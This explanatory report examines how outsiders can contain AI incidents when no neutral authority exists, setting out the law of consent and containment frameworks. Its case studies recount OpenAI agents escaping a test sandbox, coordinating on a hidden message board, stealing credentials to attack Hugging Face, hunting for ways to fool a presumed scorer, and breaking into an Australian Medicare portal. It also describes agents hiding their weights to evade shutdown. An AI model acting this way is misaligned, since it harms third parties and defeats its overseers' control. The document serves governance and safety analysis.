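# Containing AI incidents when no neutral authority exists

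## What outside containment of an AI incident involves, and who may attempt it

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour or failure of an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. Containment means stopping the incident from spreading or doing further harm, before anyone removes its cause. In most incidents the system's operator does this, because it can switch the system off. Outside containment is an attempt by others to contain an incident when they can neither rely on the operator nor command it. The operator may be a rival state, an army at war, an authority that few governments recognise, or a company that does not know what its system is doing. No international body has a right to step in and stop such a system, so outsiders who want to limit the harm have to get permission, apply pressure, or work on the parts of the problem they can reach.

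Suppose an AI agent is breaking into one country's hospitals and encrypting their patient records. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out long tasks on computers without a person approving each step. Engineers trace the traffic to a data centre across the border, in territory controlled by a de facto authority. The authority polices the territory, licenses its businesses and runs its power grid, but the neighbouring governments regard the territory as part of another state and do not recognise the authority as its government. The hospitals' government has no embassy there and no treaty with the authority. It does not know whether the authority launched the agent, tolerates it or has never heard of it.

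Containment at the source would stop the agent where it runs. Someone shuts down the machines, cuts their network connection or revokes the agent's credentials (the passwords and keys that let it into other systems). This takes physical or administrative access to the data centre, and anyone who can't get that access from its owner, its customer or the authority would have to break in. Containment at the target takes place in the hospitals, where staff fix the security holes the agent uses to get in, disconnect infected machines and restore records from backups. They need no permission from across the border, but the agent keeps running. Containment at an intermediary cuts off a service the agent depends on, such as a cloud host, a domain registry or a satellite link. An outsider needs the provider's cooperation or legal power over the provider, which may well be in a third country.

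The WannaCry attack of May 2017 gives some idea of how far outsiders can contain an incident without help from its source. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) recounts that WannaCry, a self-spreading ransomware program with no AI in it, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It locked files at over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. Microsoft had issued a repair for the flaw two months earlier, but many hospitals had not installed it. By the evening, a security researcher had halted the spread by buying a domain name that worked as an off switch. Investigators later attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea, but neither the repair nor the domain purchase had required North Korea's permission. An AI agent may be harder to stop. WannaCry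 was a fixed program whose makers had left the switch exposed, and an agent that can change its methods may have no such switch.

### How a response would run

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the fullest account of how to respond to an AI system out of control, though nobody has tried its framework in a real emergency. The framework's stages are adapted from the standard American guide to computer security incidents. First, somebody detects that a system is acting outside control and verifies that the alarm is real. Containment then keeps the damage from growing. Threat neutralisation removes the system, or whatever made it dangerous, so that the containment measures can be lifted safely. Recovery restores what the incident and the response have broken. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification to others and concentrates on the later stages.

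His subject is loss of control, which he defines, following the International AI Safety Report of 2026, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The hospital attack may not qualify. If the data centre's owner could stop the agent with one command and declines to, somebody still has control, and the outsiders' problem is political. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses a wider scale. Its researchers drew 12 scenarios from 130 earlier works, compared them by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt, and defined three degrees: deviation, which falls short of a national emergency; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which ends in human extinction. Outside containment matters most in the bounded range, where a response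 can still succeed and the holder may be unable to manage it alone.

In Gruetzemacher's framework, containment works by taking away what an AI system needs to keep operating. He lists five dependencies, roughly in order of the collateral damage from shutting each one down: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, industrial production, and power generation and distribution. Of these, outsiders across a border can reach the networks most easily, while the data centres and power stations stand on the contested territory.

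The choice of measures depends on why control failed. In accidental loss of control, no person or machine is working against the responders. For example, several AI systems may react to one another faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a flash crash. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for such cases. These are automatic cut-offs, installed beforehand, that separate the systems and allow a quick restart. Stock exchanges that halt trading in a steep fall and nuclear reactors with emergency shutdown use the same idea. In adversarial loss of control, the AI system resists, and a quick restart would give it another chance. For these cases he recommends escalating measures. Officials would authorise them step by step, at higher levels of government as the severity rises, and keep them in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. He sorts both kinds of incident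 into three classes of severity.

| Class | Escalating measures (adversarial) | Circuit-breakers (accidental) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: local measures, up to one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, AI tools deployed against it | Automatic kill switches, sealed test environments, points where a person must approve |
| 1: substantial limits on critical infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing power, coordinated international response | Emergency shutdown orders by regulators, national network segmentation, emergency controls on computing |
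| 2: widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Shutting down power and production, with catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns across several jurisdictions, separation of cross-border infrastructure |

Gruetzemacher proposes that a class of measures becomes justified once the incident's damage is of about the same order as the damage the measures would do. This is sensible advice for a government that bears both, but it is harder to apply across a border. If the hospitals' government persuades a telecom carrier to disconnect the whole territory to stop an attack that is harming its own patients, the disconnection harms other people, including patients in any hospital that relies on the same cable.

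Circuit-breakers pose a practical problem because whoever runs a facility must install them before the accident. The hospitals can fit their own, such as a rule that disconnects a ward's computers when files begin to change too fast, but not in someone else's data centre. The escalating measures depend on verification, and most of the evidence for that is at the source. Gruetzemacher describes an agent that splits its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among many household devices and leaves behind a small program, which restarts the agent when news reports suggest that restrictions are easing. Inspectors at the hospitals would not find it. An outside body that has closed only the target and the intermediary may therefore have to keep both closed while it remains unsure. Gruetzemacher accepts that indefinite containment would work, but at extreme cost.

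The framework sets geopolitics aside, which Gruetzemacher lists among its main limitations. He still concludes that no single nation could manage a major incident involving distributed and deeply embedded AI systems without either securing other nations' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. His list of measures includes a coordinated international response, but he does not explain who would coordinate it or what happens if the state that holds the system refuses. His Class 1 measures also assume that the authorities can access and control the infrastructure, and he worries that a clever AI system might have moved beyond their reach. If the system's holder is a contested actor, meaning one whose authority, good faith or duty to answer to outsiders is in dispute, the infrastructure is out of reach from the start.

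### The holder of the system and the conditions for entry

Contested actors differ in what the dispute is about. With an unrecognised authority or an occupying army, the dispute is about its right to govern the place. It can give access to the data centre, but other governments may fear that asking it to do so will strengthen its claim. If the actor is a recognised state that is a rival or a wartime enemy, it is clear whose permission is needed, but that government may refuse because it suspects espionage, does not want to admit a failure, or still hopes to use the failing system as a weapon. A company is subject to some government's law, so in principle somebody can compel it. In practice it may be contesting that government's orders, or it may not know what its own system has done. In July 2026, OpenAI was unaware for about a week that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that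 hosts AI models.

These situations call for different kinds of acceptance. Consent is permission from whoever controls the place or system for an outsider to act there. Recognition is acceptance by other states that an authority is the lawful government of a territory. Neutrality means that the outsider takes no side in the dispute and the parties believe this. The three are easily confused because all of them are present when a friendly, recognised government invites an inspector.

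In the hospital case, a team could have consent without recognition if the authority welcomed foreign engineers and gave them every password. The state that claims the territory could then object to the visit as an intrusion on its own land. That state might issue its own invitation, which other governments would accept as lawful but which would not give the engineers access to the network. If the hospitals' government sent its own security service, the authority and the claimant state might both agree in principle, but the authority might still turn the team away because people who can find a rogue agent in a network can also map the network. A technical group from a distant country would arouse less suspicion, but it would still need someone to let it in and would have to decide whose name to put on the agreement.

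### The law of consent and assistance

Under Article 20 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, if one state validly consents to an act by another, the act is not wrongful between them as long as it stays within the limits of that consent. Permission to inspect a server, for example, would not cover copying the model on it. The Commission is the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, and its articles are not a treaty, though courts and governments often treat them as a statement of existing law. The rule applies to acts by one state that would otherwise breach its obligations to another, and such acts arise mainly at the source of an incident. It does not apply to a hospital that repairs its own computers, or to a cloud host that closes an account under its own terms of service.

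Article 20 refers to consent by a state, and it is unclear whether a de facto authority can validly give that consent by inviting foreigners in. Articles 9 and 10 deal with groups of this sort but don't settle the question, because their purpose is to help decide who is responsible for a wrong. Under Article 9, the conduct of people who exercise governmental functions in the absence of the official authorities can count as the state's conduct. Under Article 10, the acts of a rebel movement count as those of the new state or government if the movement succeeds.

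Without consent, a government has narrower grounds for acting. It may take countermeasures, which are temporary breaches of its own obligations towards a state that has wronged it. Under Articles 49 to 52, these must be intended to induce that state to comply with its obligations, must be proportionate, and may not involve the threat or use of force. They normally follow a demand and an offer to negotiate, although urgent measures can come sooner. Countermeasures also require a responsible state. If a private customer rented the servers and nobody supervised him, the hospitals' government would first have to show which state had failed in which duty, on land that one state claims and another authority runs.

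A state can plead necessity under Article 25 even if the other state has done nothing wrong, but the act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. A government that could protect its hospitals by disconnecting them would struggle to show that breaking into a foreign data centre was the only way. A state also loses the plea if it contributed to the emergency, which might include leaving hospital computers unrepaired for years. Some governments claim a broader right to act where the territorial state is "unwilling or unable" to stop an attack, a doctrine that belongs to the law on the use of force.

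The closest model for help that the recipient wants is the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, which states adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. A state that needs help may ask any other party or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), even if the accident began outside its territory. It specifies what it needs, and each state that receives a request decides whether it can help and on what terms, according to the IAEA's summary of the convention. Unless they agree otherwise, the requesting state directs the operation within its territory, while the helpers keep immediate supervision of their own staff and equipment. Either side may request an end to the assistance at any time, after consultation and in writing.

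No comparable convention covers AI, but several of this one's smaller provisions would suit an AI incident well. Each party names a contact point available at all hours. Helpers must protect confidential information and use it only for the agreed assistance, which a government would want before showing foreigners its AI systems. The requesting state gives helpers immunity for acts in the course of their duties and does not sue them for damage, although a state may opt out of these protections when it joins.

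The hospitals' government could use such a treaty to bring help to its hospitals, but not to reach the data centre, because the convention gives nobody the power to send help to a state that has not asked for it. An unrecognised authority could not request help either, because only parties to the convention can. The drafters faced this problem once, with Namibia, which South Africa then administered against the will of the United Nations. They opened the convention to Namibia and let the UN Council for Namibia sign on its behalf. This gave the legal right to request help to a body that governed no territory and could not have escorted a rescue team to any site.

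The International Law Commission's 2016 articles on the protection of persons in disasters go further. They still require the affected state's consent, but they bar it from withholding consent arbitrarily. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to negotiate a binding treaty based on these articles by the end of 2027. Until states conclude and ratify one, the rule has no force as treaty law. Its reach would also be limited in an AI incident, because the "affected state" is the one where the disaster takes place, or the one that controls that territory. In the hospital case, the disaster is in the hospitals, whose government wants help, and the state where the servers are located is the one refusing. The duty would apply to that state only if the agent were also doing disastrous harm there.

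### Who has authority over AI incidents now

National regulators have most of the existing powers, each within its own market. The response to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shows the combined effect of these powers. In December 2025 Grok began generating thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, some of them minors. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* lists the reactions. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network affiliated with xAI. Brazil's chief prosecutor set a five-day deadline. American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, in effect asking intermediaries to contain the incident. xAI then blocked the images in countries where they were illegal,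 but users in some other countries could still make them.

The article blames missing diplomatic channels more than a lack of political will, and proposes that national AI safety institutes exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm crosses a border. This would probably have sped up the response, but it would not have changed the law in countries that permitted the images, and the article accepts that each government could respond only within its domestic powers. Grok was also a favourable case for regulators because everybody knew which company ran it, and that company had customers to lose in the countries that complained. A data centre under an unrecognised authority may have neither a known operator nor any business with its neighbours.

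The European Commission has the strongest powers of this kind. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which are large models with many different uses. It can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it from the European market. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are a serious threat to a company that sells in Europe, but withdrawing a model from the market does not stop a copy that is already running on somebody else's servers. The Act also does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

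Governments have begun to plan for domestic AI emergencies. China's standards committee for information security issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China now classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. In the United States, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that the federal AI Action Plan left gaps in coverage and questions about which authorities would apply. The two countries have had an agreed incident channel since September 2026. Either government can use it to warn or question the other, but it gives neither the right to enter or inspect.

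Technical preparation is also incomplete. In a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and developers had no common framework for analysing loss of control and did not agree on its warning signs. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. There was no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection might not be enough to contain an AI system, and containment could fail altogether if the system had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

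The proposed remedies include shared definitions, mandatory incident reporting, escalation drills and whistleblower protection. These are reasonable steps for a government that can summon its developers. When the actor is contested, the finding about detection is the most troubling, because the earliest warning would arise inside an organisation that outsiders cannot question, and the hospitals would learn of the agent only when they could no longer open their records.

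### Treaties drafted before a crisis

In a March 2026 paper for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will close these gaps without a crisis. They argue that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights. International institutions lack enforcement powers and technical staff. Private companies hold most of the information and have far more money than their regulators. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, and the paper says the large laboratories spend more than that in a week. A crisis could break the deadlock, but only until attention moves on.

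They therefore propose that states draft treaties now and keep them ready. Each draft would have a fixed core that settles its scope, main obligations and language, and interchangeable parts for different kinds of crisis. It would rely on existing enforcement bodies. Crossing an agreed red line would trigger a particular protocol, such as a duty to report a threat. Drafting in calm conditions also lets governments show willingness without committing money or resolving their hardest disagreements. The precedent is the agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. An American-led text was complete years before its adoption became politically possible. It was adopted in 2016 as the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

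The argument for having a text ready is persuasive on speed. The nuclear assistance convention suggests that governments can act within months of a shock, but also that acting quickly need not change the substance of what they agree. Even after Chernobyl, states agreed only to a system in which a country must request help before others provide it. The Kigali precedent is weaker than it looks because Kigali amended a working treaty, with members, meetings and procedures already in place, and AI has no such treaty.

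A more serious weakness of the drafts is that they would leave the complex questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until a treaty is about to enter into force. Wilkinson and colleagues want states to agree at the outset on how to manage compliance and enforcement, but only in general terms. Containing an incident that involves a contested actor depends on the deferred questions, because they determine whether anyone may enter, who may authorise entry, and what follows a refusal. Wilkinson and colleagues also concede that the use of any draft would depend on political will at the time.

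Their own case studies give some reason to doubt that the will would exist. They compare WannaCry with the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and conclude that crises lead to durable rules when the harm falls on all major powers alike, its cause is clear, and capable institutions already exist. The financial crisis met those conditions. The pandemic did not, because governments disputed its origin and blamed one another, and the World Health Organization could not compel them. WannaCry led to reforms within Britain but to little international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction. An AI system that attacks one country from an adversary's territory would resemble the pandemic more than the financial crisis, because one country would suffer the harm and its adversary would be suspected of causing it.

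Chatham House also recommends rapid-response teams of technical experts who could work across borders, and considers them most feasible among allies that already trust each other and share intelligence. Such teams could be very useful at the target, and perhaps with a cloud provider in an allied country. A rival government or an unrecognised authority would have little reason to admit experts from the opposing side's intelligence-sharing network.

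## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, several hundred OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. Both intrusions began in OpenAI's internal training and testing, and nobody at the company had ordered either. OpenAI could have stopped the agents but did not notice the intrusions. Hugging Face did not know whom to ask for help, and the Australian government was unaware of the Medicare intrusion.

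### How the agents left their test environment

The Hugging Face attack began during a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the full capability of its models. The agents worked inside a sandbox, a sealed computing environment without direct access to the internet. They needed to install software packages from an internal package store, and they escaped through that store.

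In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces the first attempts to May. On 8 May, an agent in a training run could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task, and it tried and failed to reach the internet through the store. On 12 May, other agents began leaving notes for one another in the store. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet and were using access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed. An internal team saw some of this at around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

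On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the store, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July.

OpenAI had its best chances to contain the incident at its source during these weeks. It could have ended the run on 27 June without anyone else's consent. Its staff repaired the store as they would after any security fault, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the agents' message board meant. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

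On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on Saturday 11 July, agents used a specially built dataset to extract the credentials of one of Hugging Face's production servers, which run its live service. By that afternoon they were running commands there, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several groups of machines. They copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Its later technical timeline, quoted in the link log skybrian-links, covers about 17,600 agent actions and ends at 14:14 UTC that day.

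### What Hugging Face could do without a suspect

Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from end to end, and that the company did not know which model powered the system. Staff closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also advised users to change their access tokens, brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Staff could take all of these containment measures at the target without identifying the attacker or getting its permission.

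Hugging Face had discovered the attack itself. It uses a language model to sort signals from its security systems, and a combination of those signals revealed the compromise. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend alerts had taken longer.

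Hugging Face staff also needed AI to work out what the agents had done, because the log of the agents' activity held more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. Hugging Face ran this one on its own machines, so the attack data and stolen credentials stayed on the company's systems. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

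Hugging Face does not regard this as an argument against filters on commercial models. It recommends that, before an incident, defenders choose and vet a model they can run themselves. In Gruetzemacher's framework, AI tools are among the mildest measures against a hostile system, but a responder who rents them needs the provider's approval during an attack.

Hugging Face could not stop the agents on the machines where they ran, because it had no access to those machines and did not know whose they were. If the attacker was misusing a commercial model, the provider could have closed the account. But the attacker might equally have been running an open-weight model on private hardware, where no provider could have intervened.

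Cutting access on 13 July therefore protected only Hugging Face. Six days later, OpenAI agents still working on ExploitGym read 956 passwords, keys and similar secrets from OpenAI's own cloud systems and took control of a machine that the package store ran on. On the same day, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator control of the store using material that earlier agents had left behind. Hugging Face also could not retrieve the code and data that the agents had already copied.

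### The revoked credentials

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Hugging Face had described an attacker that seemed to use a security-research framework and had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. OpenAI had been running a large-scale hacking benchmark that weekend, but nobody there appears to have connected the two.

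OpenAI discovered the connection to Hugging Face while responding to an alert about something else. Just after noon UTC on 19 July, its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around the package store, and about five and a half hours later responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs. The agents had been keeping files in an account at an outside company that OpenAI does not name. The responders found Hugging Face credentials among these files, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke them.

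Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of the credentials found in the agents' files in its response to the attack. Hugging Face's attacker had therefore taken the credentials in those files, and the two companies were probably investigating the same event. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account, strengthening the link. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

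Hugging Face had revoked the credentials to protect itself, and its record of the revocation later helped to identify the attacker. It is unclear when Hugging Face's staff noticed the network name, and a name in a log can just as easily belong to another victim. The identification still depended on OpenAI finding the credentials, recognising whose they were and telling the owner. A hostile state that found the same files on its servers would have good reasons to keep quiet.

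Once OpenAI knew, it could intervene directly in its own systems. On 20 July responders blocked the benchmark and cut most of the test environment's external traffic. By 23 July staff reported shutting down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. By Gruetzemacher's definition this was hardly a loss of control, since OpenAI regained control within days by ordinary means.

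### Investigators invited by the company

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published a proposal on 28 July for independent inquiries into incidents of this kind and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. No regulator had ordered an inquiry, and OpenAI admitted the investigators voluntarily. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

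OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read date from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI added about whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigators could describe the terms of their access and say whether they thought a removal was important, and they report no important removals beyond those they mark in the text. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

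They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board improvised in the package store. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Some 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public. Much of the trouble began with unsolvable tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be exploited in the way the task requires, and agents given those targets looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could generate the correct answers. They wrote in their reasoning that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, and they looked for ways to fool this check, although OpenAI had never set one up.

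Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted clues about the scorer, which differs from what the two companies had concluded. In a later account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face inferred that the agents had expected to find the benchmark's reference solutions on its servers. OpenAI also describes an attempt to steal solutions. The difference matters to a target because agents looking for the scorer would probably have kept coming even if Hugging Face had deleted the solutions.

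The inquiry also found that a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment around the start of 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators the investigators had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, a day before Hugging Face cut access. The investigators do not know why the runs ended, but the cause probably had nothing to do with Hugging Face's defences. Cutting access still mattered, because other agents were still copying source code on 13 July.

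An invited investigator can test the material it receives and ask for more. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. They estimated from the matches that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They pointed out the gaps, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196, some of which they already had. When OpenAI's own safety filters obstructed the analysis, as commercial filters had obstructed Hugging Face's, the company turned them off. This is good reason to trust the findings on what the agents did between 8 and 13 July.

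The findings cover much less of what OpenAI did. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, and the period it covered ended six days before the alert of 19 July. The week in which OpenAI failed to notice the attack matters most to an outside body, but the public knows about it only from OpenAI's account. Wijk and colleagues could not check that account because they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

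The access also fell short of METR's own standard. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators read transcripts and spoke with nine researchers, but they could not run the main model, which the company had locked away. Their remit also excluded how the behaviour originated in training. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and could not rule out that this model, which had taken part in the attack, had misled them.

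The investigators also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting an inquiry. They write that this affected their judgement in drafting the report and negotiating removals, although they stand by their conclusions. An aviation accident board has less reason to worry about this because it does not need the airline's invitation. In July 2026 there would probably have been no inquiry without an invitation, and OpenAI deserves some credit for giving the investigators wider access when they asked.

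### The breach of the Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour and found the breach of the Australian Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

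On 18 June (early morning on 19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read internal files and settings and wrote a small test file.

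OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said the Medicare system itself was never compromised, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised the official investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the intrusion.

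OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws. The agency's staff found the message the following afternoon during their daily check of the inbox. They began to verify it after the weekend, and on 15 September they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach on 19 September, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

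The government depended on OpenAI for most of what it knew. The Signals Directorate helped arrange a call with the company's security team in San Francisco, scheduled for five days later. Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, because ministerial staff worried the company would announce the breach first. Ministers initially said the agents' visits to three other government sites had been normal use. By early October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

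Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

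The committee asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon answered that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. OpenAI did have a higher channel, as Marles had met Altman about a week before the email arrived. OpenAI's security team already knew of the breach when they met, but it is unclear whether Altman did.

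### What Australia could compel

Australia had no rule requiring AI companies to report incidents of this kind. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its "voluntary actions", and that it would support a mandatory one. A rapid review by government agencies recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November but did not publish the review's findings.

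Criminal law gave Australia little more to work with. In September the government was considering a law-enforcement response, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The federal police later told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news report. The report also states that the agent had broken no current law, but the absence of a complaint does not show that the access was lawful. The difficulty is probably intent, since computer intrusion offences usually depend on what a person knew or meant to do, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agent to break in.

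The government is therefore considering an offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing such harm, which would apply whether or not the company knew. It also plans a regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. Legislation is due in 2027, and OpenAI is unlikely to face any consequences for the June breach.

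By the time Australia heard of the agent, OpenAI had found no sign of continuing access, so there was nothing left to shut down. If the agent had still been active, the government could have taken the portal offline and asked OpenAI to end the run, but it had no evident power to order the company to do so. Australia could have taken countermeasures under the law of state responsibility only if the United States had committed a wrongful act, and nothing suggests that the American government was involved in the breach. Australia did have influence over OpenAI, which wanted its business and goodwill, and that was enough to bring a senior executive to Sydney afterwards.

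American law does not make OpenAI disclose such incidents, but the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days and the most serious within two, according to Fortune (2026). If a 15-day limit had applied in Australia from 12 August, the notice would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before it came. But a minor breach of a statistics portal might not have counted as serious. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether companies meet the European deadlines. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, but would not say when it received the report.

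### The delays in days

The table counts calendar days, with the Medicare dates in Australian time. OpenAI may have found the Medicare breach before 12 August, so it may have stayed silent for longer than the table shows.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's discovery | 9 days (11 to 20 July) | Up to 54 days (19 June to 12 August) |
| OpenAI's discovery to its notice to the victim | Same day | At least 29 days (to 10 September) |
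| Break-in to the victim closing off access | 2 days (to 13 July) | 88 days (to 15 September) |
| Break-in to the first public disclosure | 5 days (to 16 July) | 97 days (to 24 September) |

Hugging Face closed off access quickly because it detected the attack itself. OpenAI notified Hugging Face promptly, on 20 July, but by then it had been safe from the agents for a week. Services Australia detected nothing and had to wait for OpenAI to notify it.

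The Medicare portal went offline 88 days after the breach. OpenAI took about 54 days to discover the breach and did not disclose it for about another 29. Services Australia took the last five to find the email, verify the flaw and act. A legal deadline for reporting would shorten only the second period, because the deadline cannot start running until the company knows about the breach. Shortening the first requires someone to monitor the agents while they run. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. He said this monitoring enabled OpenAI to notify the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours, about a week before the hearing.

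## The agent fleet on Tencent's cloud

Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, AI agents on the cloud service of Tencent, the Chinese technology company behind WeChat, tried to get around the defences of Amap, a navigation app owned by Tencent's competitor Alibaba. They made more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from the app. In a typical task, an agent had to find out which entrance most visitors use at a particular zoo, park, museum or hospital. Unlike the company responsible for the Medicare breach, which informed Australia itself, Tencent gave no warning. A group of volunteers discovered the agents, published its findings and exchanged messages with the agents while they were still running.

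The harm was small. Most of the attempts failed, the agents were seeking information that Amap displays publicly, and the volunteers found no sign that the agents had entered a private system. The case is therefore weak evidence about how to contain a dangerous system. It is more useful as a record of what private researchers can see and do from outside, and of how a company in another jurisdiction responds to publicity.

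### How the volunteers found the fleet

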